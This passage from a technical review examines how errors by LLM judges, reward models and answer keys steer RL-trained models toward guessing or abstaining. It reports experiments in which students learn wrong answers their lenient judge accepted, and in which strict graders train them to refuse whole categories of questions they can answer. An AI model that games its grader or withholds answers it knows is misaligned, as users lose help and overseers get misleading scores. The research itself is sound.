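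Unusual formats can also cause false acceptances. *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports a test in which judges had the reference answers to 471 mathematics questions and were given meaningless replies, such as a lone "{". Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted 29.7% of the replies that consisted of empty symbols, while the much larger Qwen2.5-72B accepted 0.4%. But *Checking the Checkers* cites another experiment in which Qwen2.5-72B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 66.8% of the time on average. Such different results for one model suggest that the rate depends heavily on the exact reply and probably on the judging prompt.

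### References and what the judge knows

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested how much it helps a judge to have a reference answer and to be able to answer the question itself. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions on business and finance, with full reference answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, an existing test. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three annotators graded each of the 1,200 responses, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the annotators reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges. Because each judge had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate those it got right from those it got wrong.

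The next table gives kappa between two of the judges and the human annotators, when the judge marked one response at a time.

| Judge | Question the judge had answered | No reference | Human-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Correctly | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Incorrectly | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | Correctly | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Phi 4 | Incorrectly | 0.03 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, the judges did little better than chance on questions they couldn't answer. A human-written reference mostly fixed this and lowered both α and β. The small Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with references than GPT-4o could without them. But the reference has to be correct. On questions GPT-4o had answered wrongly, its kappa for choosing between a right and a wrong response was 0.30 with no reference and 0.16 with its own wrong answer as the reference. The judges also accepted wrong answers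 more often when the answers were their own.

Kappa combines wrong acceptances and wrong rejections into one number, so p* cannot be calculated from these figures. They do show where a reference-free judge is least reliable. If the judge and the model in training have similar knowledge, the judge's verdicts are least informative on the questions the model should learn to decline.

This finding also helps explain why short factual questions can look easy to grade. Krumdick and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which model judges agreed closely with people on short-answer questions. A judge that is given the correct answer mostly has to compare two phrases, whereas Yue and Vance's judge had to rely on its own knowledge of the trivia.

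### Hard questions and strong models

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, separated the effect of the question from the effect of the model answering it. They had 15 models answer about 4,400 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and used the same models to judge the answers without reference answers. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it, with 64 attempts per model.

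Difficulty mainly affected β. Judges recognised right answers less often as problems got harder, but how often they caught wrong answers did not vary consistently with difficulty. One likely reason is that a judge without a reference tends to solve the problem itself and compare the results. If its own solution is wrong, it rejects a right answer. The previous section's false-rejection rates for the hardest and easiest problems come from this experiment.

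The strength of the answering model mainly affected α, because stronger models make more plausible mistakes, which judges are less likely to catch. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the share of wrong answers caught fell from 0.68 to 0.17 as the answering model got stronger, so α rose from 0.32 to 0.83. At t = 0.5, an α of 0.32 lowers the threshold unless β is at least as high. At an α of 0.83, guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones.

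A more capable judge helps only in some cases. Zhou and colleagues found that models that solved more problems were also better judges on problems of medium difficulty, but not on easy ones. GPT-4o was sometimes no more useful than a 7-billion-parameter model for filtering answers, particularly those from a strong model.

### Wrong answer keys

A reference-guided judge or a rule-based checker can compare answers flawlessly and still grade them wrongly if the reference is wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, and found faults in 15. Some had an incorrect final answer, and others reached the correct one by invalid reasoning. *Checking the Checkers* also lists errors in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming test, and in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded mathematical reasoning.

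A wrong reference answer mostly causes false rejections. A judge that follows it rejects every right answer to the question, but accepts a wrong answer only if that answer contains the same mistake. Krumdick and colleagues confirmed this pattern by giving judges deliberately altered references. The judges rejected many right answers and accepted few wrong ones, although they occasionally identified the reference as wrong and overruled it. An unrelated reference from another question did not have this effect.

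If a fifth of the answer keys were wrong and the grader were otherwise perfect, β would be 0.2 and p* at t = 0.5 would be about 0.63. This β is an average over all questions. When the key is correct, the threshold stays at 0.5, and when the key is wrong, a right answer earns nothing. A model that can't tell which keys are wrong has reason to be a little more cautious on every question. If it can learn which topics have bad keys, it has reason to abstain on those topics even when it knows the answer.

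### Errors that judges share

If different judges made unrelated mistakes, a second judge from another developer could correct the first. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how closely the mistakes of nine models were related. The models came from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. They read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Each pair had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct.

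The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. For nine judges it gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. More judges with the same correlation would never bring the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of items and the best single model on 71.8%.

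The task was not answer grading. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings. But the result was similar when the models picked the better of two replies, which is closer to grading. In that test, the nine judges were worth about two independent votes.

Jain and colleagues' data suggest that judges also share false acceptances. A majority vote of their 14 judges caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. The vote rejected a comment if at least seven judges flagged it. If each judge had independently caught 25% of the invalid comments, that would have happened to only about 4% of them. So the judges tended to catch and miss the same invalid comments. Missing verdicts counted against a comment, which may explain part of the difference. Letting any four judges veto a comment raised the share caught to 30.9%, and the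 panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid comments. But it accepted 69% of the invalid ones (α = 0.69), so guessing would still always have a higher expected score than abstaining at t = 0.5.

### Fixed answers and changing models

Each of these rates depends on both the grader and the answers it grades. In Zhou and colleagues' results, α more than doubled when stronger models wrote the answers. *Checking the Checkers* notes that almost every published rate comes from a fixed set of outputs, whereas a grader used in training grades answers that keep changing, partly in response to its own verdicts. The survey recommends measuring both error rates on the trained model's own answers, at the start and end of training.

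Abstention also changes which answers are graded. The audits mostly sampled models that answered every question. A model that has learned to decline when unsure will give fewer wrong answers, and those will be ones it was confident about. If confident mistakes are more plausible, α on the remaining answers will be higher than in the audits, and the incentive to guess will be stronger.

Most of the judges with published rates here are small or date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest models of late 2026 may well know enough to catch mistakes that these judges missed, but the models being graded have also improved, so α may not have fallen.

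## How judges treat confident tone, hedging and "I don't know"

The audits measured error rates on answers in the models' own wording, but a model can give the same answer as "15 June", "It is certainly 15 June" or "I'm not sure, but I think it was 15 June". A grader that checks only correctness should give all three the same mark. Many model judges don't, so α and β depend partly on tone. However, a model can change its tone without changing how often it answers, and most experiments in this area measure only tone.

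### The same answer with and without a hedge

EMBER, a benchmark from *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), contains 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and New Bing gave to trivia and search questions, with a human verdict on each. GPT-4o wrote two more versions of every answer, one with a phrase of certainty such as "I am confident that" and one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but". People then checked and polished the rewrites. Five model judges saw the reference answers and marked each version correct or incorrect.

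The table covers the 1,000 answers from GPT-4, of which 844 were right. The last column shows the result of the threshold formula for each judge's error rates at t = 0.5.

| Judge | Right answers accepted: plain, hedged | Wrong answers accepted: plain, hedged | p* at t = 0.5: plain, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0%, 47.8% | 53.2%, 12.8% | Always answer, never answer |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8%, 91.8% | 32.1%, 23.8% | 0.29, 0.39 |
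| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6%, 77.4% | 14.7%, 10.2% | 0.52, 0.59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5%, 88.5% | 8.3%, 11.5% | 0.53, 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7%, 73.7% | 17.9%, 11.4% | 0.43, 0.62 |

Hedging made four of the five judges, all except GPT-4-turbo, stricter with both right and wrong answers. The size of the penalty also depended on which system wrote the answer. Hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate for right answers by 19 points when GPT-4 wrote them, but by only 6.6 points when New Bing did.

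These judges favored plain statements over confident ones. When answers included phrases of certainty, GPT-4o accepted 91.2% of the right ones and 16.7% of the wrong ones, both slightly lower than the rates for plain answers.

Some of the hedged answers in EMBER are close to refusals. One begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then names an actor. A judge that can choose only between "correct" and "incorrect" might reasonably treat this as a failure to answer, so part of the penalty for hedging may come from the lack of a third option.

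Human judges barely reacted to the wording. Nine people, three for each version, graded 100 answers with the references in view. Their accuracy was 87.3% on plain answers, 87.3% on emphatic ones and 87.0% on hedged ones. GPT-4o's accuracy in judging GPT-4's answers fell from about 91% to 76%. The human sample is small, and overall accuracy could hide stricter grading, because rejecting more right answers lowers it while rejecting more wrong answers raises it. But right answers outnumber wrong ones by more than five to one in the full set, so a penalty as large as GPT-4o's would have visibly lowered the human judges' accuracy.

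Access to a reference answer probably affects how judges treat hedging. People who don't know the answer have good reason to treat a hedge as evidence that a response is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), hedged answers from language models were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI system that hedged when its own estimate of uncertainty was high. They accepted 49% of the correct statements that it hedged needlessly, compared with 87% without the hedge, but the experiment was too small for the difference to be statistically significant. A judge with the reference answer has no such reason to rely on the hedge, because it adds no information about whether the response is right.

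### Reward models and later judges

Reward models usually work without a reference answer and learn from people's choices between responses. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence affected two reward models' scores. They attached a random confidence score to each response, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), along with an instruction explaining the scale. When two responses differed only in this number, the reward models consistently scored the one with the higher number better, whether people had originally preferred or rejected the response.

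Leng and colleagues then tried two corrections in training with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. The first retrains the reward model on copies of each response with high and low confidence attached, so that it favors high confidence on the preferred response and low confidence on the rejected one. The second leaves the reward model alone. It removes the stated confidence s (rescaled to run from 0 to 1), scores the remaining text as r, compares r with a running average r̄, and sets the reward to

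r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5).

A response therefore earns more by stating high confidence if it scores above average, and low confidence if it scores below. Both corrections tie confidence to human preferences or to the reward model's own scores, which can be wrong, and neither uses the true answer.

The next table gives results for Llama-3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy.

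| Training | Calibration error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.208 | 71.8% |
| PPO with confidence requests, uncorrected reward | 0.222 | 77.5% |
| PPO with retrained reward model | 0.121 | 77.1% |
| PPO with adjusted reward | 0.046 | 77.0% |

The corrections made the stated confidence much more accurate and left the share of right answers almost unchanged. When Llama-3-8B answered without writing out its reasoning, uncorrected training that asked for confidence increased calibration error on five of the six tests. Ordinary PPO, which didn't ask for confidence, reduced it on four of the six. This fits the explanation, since a bias toward high stated confidence can only affect responses that state their confidence.

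Both experiments date from 2024, but newer reward models have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard ranking of reward models. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to questions on general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. All five models scored plainly stated wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers, although the reverse would be better. Their accuracy at picking the right answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged.

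*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) traces the penalty to the human raters whose judgments went into the training data, citing studies in which raters marked down expressions of uncertainty and missed more factual errors in assertive text. Those findings don't contradict EMBER's result, because EMBER's human judges could look up the answer.

Model judges also reward confidence in tasks with no single right answer. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), models grading job interviews scored confident answers 3.28 on average and hedged ones 2.61. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), models acting as peer reviewers consistently gave higher scores to confident rewrites of the same paper, sometimes enough to turn a rejection into an acceptance. An employer or a journal might legitimately value confidence, so these results are weaker evidence of error than a judge rejecting a correct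 answer.

The judge's instructions can greatly change how much it favours an assertive answer. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two candidate answers more assertive and measured how far the judge's verdict probabilities shifted towards that answer. The shift was 0.04 to 0.11 with the baseline prompt, 0.08 to 0.14 with a second prompt and at most 0.02 with a third.

None of these later experiments repeats EMBER's design with a current judge. The strongest judges of late 2026 may no longer reject hedged answers that match the reference, since wording usually affected larger judges less than smaller ones in EMBER. But GPT-4o's 19-point drop is a reason not to assume this.

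### When tone affects the decision to answer

Suppose GPT-4o is the judge, with the error rates in the EMBER table, and "I don't know" earns 0.5. A model that is 50% sure of an answer can expect these scores:

| Reply | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.553 |
| "I don't know" | 0.500 |
| Hedged answer | 0.426 |

With this judge, a plain answer scores higher than a hedged one at every level of confidence, so a model that can choose its wording should drop the hedge and answer. The penalty on hedged right answers therefore changes how sure the model sounds, while its effective threshold for answering stays at 0.43, the value for plain answers.

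The penalty changes the decision to answer only if the model can't drop the hedge, for example because earlier training taught it to hedge whenever it is unsure. Such a model has a confidence threshold of 0.62 for answering, so at 50% confidence it does better to abstain. If a developer trains a model to hedge honestly and then uses this kind of judge to reward it, the model could learn to abstain more or to hedge less, depending on whether training first weakens its habit of answering when unsure or its habit of hedging.

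A bonus for confident wrong answers would matter more, because it raises α. But most of the evidence compares confident wording with hedged wording, so the "bonus" is mainly the absence of the hedge penalty. It can raise α only to the extent that models stop hedging their wrong answers, and most of those already carry no hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence*, the unhedged share was 75.3% for wrong answers and 88.9% for right ones. With those shares and EMBER's figures for GPT-4o, removing every hedge would lower the effective threshold only from about 0.45 to 0.43. This rough estimate combines different models and questions, but it suggests that dropping hedges adds little to the incentive to guess.

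Hedging is also a poor substitute for abstention as a measure of what a model knows. Liu and Cohan (2026) compared the hedges of 13 models with their confidence in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, measuring confidence by how consistently each model repeated the same claim when sampled again. The average confidence behind different hedges fell within a narrow range, and the confidence behind a given hedge shifted between tasks. For Qwen3-32B, the ranking of hedges by confidence had a correlation of 0.88 between tasks when unhedged sentences counted as a category, but only 0.27 without them. So the main distinction was between hedging and not hedging.

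EMBER, Leng and colleagues' experiments and Fein and colleagues' test all compare one answer with another, and none of them grades a reply that gives no answer. They therefore support a claim about overconfident wording but not one about abstention. A reward model might treat "I don't know" as the most extreme hedge and score it below a fabrication, which would strongly discourage abstention, but testing this would require grading actual abstentions.

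### Recognising an abstention

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* mainly studies using a confidence score to abstain after training. It also includes a human check of five judges that could label a reply correct, wrong or abstained. The check used 300 replies to trivia and search questions, a third each from models before training, models trained only for accuracy and models trained to abstain. All figures are counts out of 300.

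| Judge | Agreement with people | False acceptances | False rejections | Wrong answers and abstentions confused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 273 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 283 | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT 5.5 | 278 | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 277 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 286 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

Gpt-oss-20b and Gemini 3.6 Flash have similar overall agreement but make opposite errors. If 150 of the replies were right answers and 150 were wrong ones, the effective threshold at t = 0.5 would be about 0.60 with gpt-oss-20b and 0.42 with Gemini. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would therefore be worth giving with Gemini as the judge but not with gpt-oss-20b, even though both are recent models and had the reference answer. The check did not include Qwen2.5-72B, the model that supplied the training rewards in the same experiments.

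Confusion between wrong answers and abstentions was very rare, but the sample is too small to show that it is negligible. Only the models trained to abstain had instructions allowing "I don't know". Based on their abstention rates on each dataset, their 100 replies would include only about 26 abstentions. Gpt-oss-20b misread none of them, but a judge that misreads 10% of abstentions would still have about a 6% chance of misreading none of 26.

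These abstentions were also easy to recognise. The models had to put a short final answer in a box, with "I don't know" given as one of the examples, and the judge saw only what was in the box. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) also makes abstentions easy to recognise, by fine-tuning a model to abstain only with one fixed "I don't know" phrase.

Abstentions are harder to identify in free-form replies. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether replies to mathematics problems expressed an abstention. Half the problems lacked necessary information. GPT-4o agreed with human labels on 92% of replies from the original Qwen2.5-7B and on 97% from a version trained to write the word "Abstain", probably because of the fixed keyword. During training, a text match for that keyword determined the abstention reward, so GPT-4o's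 mistakes could affect only the evaluation.

*Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models* (2026) reports 89% agreement between a model judge and people on 200 replies. The judge labelled 44% of them abstentions and people labelled 46%, and the paper concludes that the errors don't systematically shift the measured rate. That conclusion is reasonable for estimating how often a model abstains, but a training reward depends on each verdict. The published percentages imply that the judge missed about 13 of 92 abstentions and wrongly labelled about 9 of 108 other replies as abstentions. If a grader marked those 13 as wrong answers, the misreading rate m would be 0.14, which would lower a threshold of 0.5 to 0.43 if the grader were otherwise perfect.

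Judges make many of these mistakes on replies that people also disagree about. The judge in that experiment tended to miss replies that rejected a question's false premise with a bare "no". *DeclineCraft* (2026) asked three people to sort 70 replies to unanswerable questions into abstentions, denials of the premise and attempted answers. The average kappa between two people was 0.57, compared with 0.74 between the judge and a person. Merging abstentions and denials raised these figures to 0.67 and 0.82. *AbstentionBench* (2025) gave its annotators a separate label for partial abstentions. Developers have to choose a reward for these borderline replies, and their choice can shift the incentive to answer or abstain even if the judge follows its instructions perfectly.

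The opposite mistake, reading an answer as an abstention, rewards hedged guesses. Suppose a judge marks "I'm not sure, but perhaps 15 June" correct when the date is right and treats it as an abstention when the date is wrong. If the date has probability p of being right and an abstention earns t, the reply earns p + (1 − p)t on average. This is more than the t earned by a plain "I don't know" whenever p is above zero, so the option of hedging gives the model a reason to guess when it would otherwise abstain.

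Judges sometimes label non-abstentions as abstentions. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents decline tasks they shouldn't carry out, the judge disagreed with the human majority on 4 of 200 replies and made this error in all four. The grading prompt in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, like SimpleQA's, marks hedged false statements incorrect, so hedging doesn't protect a wrong answer. But it also lists "Hedging and guessing are not allowed" among the conditions for a correct answer, so a judge that applied the prompt literally would also reject a hedged right answer.

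## Training experiments that control the grader's errors

The formula for the effective threshold predicts that a grader that accepts too many wrong answers will train a model to guess, and that one that rejects too many right answers will train it to abstain. Yue and Vance tested this in 814 training runs, varying the grader while keeping most of the training recipe fixed. Abstention changed in the predicted direction. But training with strict graders also led models to refuse nearly a whole category of questions that they could answer, which no single pair of error rates would predict.

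### Students, graders and cuts

The models being trained, called students, were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each run, the student trained on 750 short factual questions from one of three collections: TriviaQA, PopQA or NQ-open. It replied with a few words or "I don't know". Abstaining earned half credit, so the intended threshold t was 0.5. Training used GRPO for 120 steps, with 32 questions per step and eight replies to each, so each question came up about five times. Yue and Vance then tested the student on about 750 new questions from the same collection.

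The graders included an answer key, five reference-free judges of roughly the students' own size, and a much stronger reference-free judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5. In some runs, one of the small judges, Qwen3.5-9B, also saw the reference answer. Yue and Vance built other graders from fixed lists of verdicts so that they could change the verdict on a chosen question without changing anything else. They also tested two possible remedies, having the student grade itself and giving more credit for abstaining. To measure a student's actual performance, they counted an answer as right if either the answer key or a separate check by Sonnet accepted it. Human annotators agreed with Sonnet's check on 93% of the items they could settle.

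Each small judge started at a default cut of 0.5. Yue and Vance then raised the cut until the judge accepted as many of the untrained student's answers as the answer key did (the key-matched cut), or until it accepted 50% or 35% of them. Changing the judge's instructions worked much less well. The Qwen3.5 judge still accepted 68% of one student's answers and 76% of the other's when told to approve only answers it was certain about.

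A judge so strict that it accepts fewer answers than are right must reject some right answers, however much it knows. If a share ρ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share A of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. On the PopQA training questions, 83% of Llama's answers were right, so any judge that accepts only 35% of them has a false-rejection rate β of at least 0.58.

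### Lenient and strict judges

The next table compares the formula with the students' behavior for four of the small judges on PopQA. The p* columns show the formula's result for each judge's error rates on the untrained student's answers, and the abstention columns show how often the trained students declined new questions.

| Cut | Llama: p* | Llama: abstention | Qwen: p* | Qwen: abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
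| Default | Always answer to 0.49 | 1–10% | 0.23–0.46 | 5–22% |
| Key-matched | 0.54–0.60 | 10–26% | Same as 50% cut | Same as 50% cut |
| 50% accepted | 0.82–0.85 | 36–48% | 0.65–0.67 | 42–48% |
| 35% accepted | Never answer | 57–64% | 0.88–0.96 | 60–71% |

Both students abstain more as p* rises. Qwen abstains more than Llama at a similar p* because it is less accurate. On the training questions, 65% of Qwen's answers were right, compared with 83% of Llama's.

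At its default cutoff, the Qwen3.5 judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained students' answers, many of them wrong, and the students learned to answer nearly everything. On new PopQA questions, the Llama student gave 18 wrong answers per 100 after training with this judge, compared with 11 after training with the answer key. The Qwen student gave 31, compared with 10. Training with the lenient judge taught the Qwen student almost nothing about when to abstain. Graded with the true verdicts, it scored 65.3 out of 100 before training, 65.5 after training with the judge and 71.4 after training with the key.

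The students also learned some of the particular wrong answers that their judge accepted, but only for the training questions. On those questions, a judge accepted its own student's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points. The students' general readiness to answer did carry over to new questions, and the judge's error rates were enough to explain it. Yue and Vance trained other students with a grader that made random errors at the lenient judge's rates, and their abstention rate on new questions differed by only 0.4 points from that of the judge's own students.

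Tightening the Qwen3.5 judge reduced wrong answers. At the 35% cut, Qwen gave 2 wrong answers per 100 and Llama gave 0.4. But right answers also decreased, and Llama's score fell to 69.0, compared with 80.7 before any training. Qwen scored best at the 50% cut, with 70.4, after excluding one run in six that ended up refusing every question.

Even at the strictest cutoff, Llama answered more than a third of new questions, probably because the judges' rejections were concentrated on certain questions.

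### Losing the capitals of former states

Yue and Vance noticed in the training data that the judges often rejected correct answers about the capitals of former states. So they wrote new questions about the capitals of 270 former states, such as the Ottoman Empire and Yugoslavia, and 65 present-day states. Before training, Llama could correctly name the capitals of 187 of the former states and all 65 present-day states.

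After training with the Qwen3.5 judge at its 35% cut, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had known, but only 1% of the present-day ones. Seventeen of its 750 training questions had asked for the capital of a former state. Llama had answered twelve of them correctly, but the judge had rejected eleven of those answers. With the other three judges, Llama lost 89–94% of the former-state capitals it had known. Qwen lost 53–82% of those it had known, depending on the judge.

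The formula explains much of this if each category has its own error rates. On the new capital questions, the judge would have accepted 13% of Llama's right answers about former states and 86% of those about present-day ones. A model that is certain of a capital can therefore expect 0.13 for naming it if the state is a former one and 0.86 if it is a present-day one, compared with 0.5 for "I don't know". Abstaining is the better policy for former states and answering is better for present-day ones, but the average β doesn't show this difference.

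A strict grader might also make a student stop giving its less familiar answers first, regardless of how the grader treats their category. To measure this effect, Yue and Vance trained students with an answer key that rejected right answers at random, and compared runs in which the students abstained equally often. With random rejections, Llama lost 50% of the former-state capitals and Qwen lost 19%. So strictness alone explains about half of Llama's loss, and the rest is due to which answers the judge rejected.

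The most direct evidence comes from editing a grader's verdicts by hand. Yue and Vance copied the Qwen3.5 judge's rejections at the lenient, key-matched cut, then changed only the verdicts on the twelve former-state answers. Llama refused to answer 5% of the new questions about former-state capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90% when it rejected them all. Each figure is an average of three runs, which ranged from 0% to 13% in the first case and from 79% to 100% in the second. Llama's overall abstention rate on new PopQA questions was 8% in the first case and 6% in the second, so a developer who watched only that rate would not have noticed that Llama had stopped answering most questions in one category.

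Another version of the test used the Mistral judge's rejections at the 35% cut and varied how many of the twelve answers the grader rejected. Each figure in this table is the average of two runs.

| Former-state answers rejected, out of 12 | Former-state capitals Llama refused | Former-state capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

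The row with four rejections does not fit the formula, even with separate rates for each category. The grader accepted eight of the twelve right answers, so a student certain of a capital could expect about 0.67 for naming it, more than the 0.5 for abstaining. Llama still refused 85% of these capitals. Training with live judges had the same effect, with the student refusing most of a category when the judge tended to reject only part of it. After training at the 35% cut, Llama refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

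The students were over-abstaining, because they still knew most of the capitals they declined to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" while the trained Llama was generating its reply, it gave the right capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about. Across all four judges, the figure was 95% for Llama and 90% for Qwen.

The same thing happened with a second kind of question, "In what country is X?". The judges had rejected 62% of Llama's confident correct answers to such questions in training. On a fresh set of PopQA questions, Llama refused 83% of the country questions it had answered confidently and correctly before training. It refused 42% when trained with random rejections of similar strictness, and 3% when trained with the answer key. This set contained only 85 such questions, but the gap is far larger than chance would produce.

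These losses don't appear in the overall figures, because students trained with the strict judges withheld fewer answers in other categories. Across all three collections, they withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for students that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often. Developers would have to break the figures down by question type to find the problem.

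### A vote of five judges

Combining judges did not stop the students from refusing questions they could answer. Yue and Vance had all five small judges vote, accepted an answer if at least three approved it, and set the cutoffs so that the vote accepted 35% of answers. The vote distinguished right from wrong answers better than each judge did alone, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve former-state answers, depending on the student. The students refused to name 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they knew.

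The judges came from different developers but often rejected the same correct answers. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three judges in the comparison also rejected it in 76–88% of cases. This is consistent with Kohli's finding that nine judges amount to about two independent votes. A looser voting rule, set to accept as many wrong answers as single judges did at the 50% cut, would have rejected only two to four of the twelve answers. Yue and Vance did not train students with this rule.

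Students refused fewer of these questions when the judge knew the answers. In six runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, the students refused none of the capitals they had known before training. Students of the small judge that saw the reference answers also refused almost no former-state capitals at the judge's default threshold. When Yue and Vance tightened that judge until it accepted only 35% of answers, its students began refusing them, though less often than students of judges without a reference.

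### An answer key that taught total refusal

NQ-open tests the formula without a model judge. Its answer key rejected 37–39% of correct answers, compared with 4–13% on the other two collections. If false acceptances were negligible, the effective threshold on NQ-open was about 0.5/0.62, or 0.8. A student should therefore have kept answering questions it was more than 80% likely to get right.

Llama came closer to this than Qwen. It abstained on 70% of new questions and scored 59.8, slightly below its 61.1 before training. But four of the six Qwen runs ended with the model replying "I don't know" to every question. Qwen did have questions worth answering, because with Sonnet as the judge it scored 60.5 on the same collection and none of its runs collapsed. The four collapsed models had also lost knowledge. When forced to answer, they matched the key on 4% of new questions, compared with 26%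 for Qwen before training.

The key rejected answers to all kinds of questions, so Qwen could not avoid the rejections by refusing just one category. Random rejections had a similar effect elsewhere, and 17 of the 91 runs with them ended in almost total refusal.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer an explanation for such collapses that doesn't depend on grader errors. Suppose a model answers a question with probability a, and let v be the log-odds of answering, log(a/(1 − a)). Training adjusts v. The push from the reward is

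a(1 − a) × (expected score of answering − score of abstaining).

The usual penalty for drifting from the original model pulls v back toward its starting value, but that pull is also multiplied by a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5 and about 0.001 at a = 0.001, so the effects of the reward and the penalty on v are both about 250 times weaker at the lower value. Once a model has almost stopped answering, neither gives it much of a push to resume.

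The model can stop answering even questions it knows because one network answers all the questions. Lowering v on the many questions where answering loses points also lowers it on the rest. If each question had its own independent v, the model would keep answering the ones it knows, because answering them scores better than abstaining. Che and colleagues show that, in their model of training, collapse happens only if answering every question scores worse on average than abstaining on every question.

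Che and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions, using a program to grade the answers. The model's first token was a choice between answering and refusing, so they could read the exact probability of answering. On 500 new questions that the model could answer reliably, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps in all three runs. When forced to answer those questions, the model was still right 94–97% of the time. When the researchers removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so the losses on hard questions had caused the model to refuse easy ones. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering fell just as quickly and stayed low for roughly 6,000 steps before recovering.

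Grader errors can make this kind of collapse more likely. If α and β are the same for every question and the model's average accuracy is p̄, answering everything earns an average of α + (1 − α − β)p̄ per question. This is less than the credit t for abstaining exactly when p̄ is below the effective threshold p*, so the threshold applies to average accuracy over a set of questions as well as to individual questions.

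On NQ-open, Qwen was below that point even without grader errors. Yue and Vance's figures imply that about 40% of its answers to new questions were right before training, so a perfect grader would have given an average reward of 0.40 per answer, 0.10 less than the reward for abstaining. The answer key accepted only about 26% of the answers, which widened the gap to 0.24. That may be why Qwen collapsed when graded by the answer key but not when graded by Sonnet. Che and colleagues' account doesn't fit this case perfectly, because their collapsed model still knew its answers and the collapsed Qwen models mostly didn't.

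### All or nothing on school mathematics

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested the average-accuracy threshold more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct number, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the training problems it answered. At that accuracy, answering and abstaining earn the same average reward when λ is 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. They trained the model for 100 steps at penalties above and below this value.

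| Penalty λ | Accuracy at which answering breaks even | Runs | Abstention on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.37 | 2 | 1% and 3% |
| 1.88 | 0.65 | 1 | 3% |
| 2.93 | 0.75 | 1 | 6% |
| 9.4 | 0.90 | 2 | 99% or more |

The model answered nearly every problem or refused nearly every problem, depending on the penalty. At the two lower penalties, it attempted most of the problems it had little chance of solving. At the highest penalty, it refused even problems that it had solved in all eight attempts before training. If it had applied the threshold to each problem, it would have answered the easy ones and abstained on the hard ones, with the dividing line moving as the penalty rose.

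The run with a penalty of 2.93 kept answering, although that was above the predicted break-even value. Within 40 steps, its accuracy rose past the 0.75 needed to break even, before the losses had trained it to stop answering. At a penalty of 9.4, accuracy reached only 0.80 in one run and 0.77 in the other, well short of the 0.90 needed.

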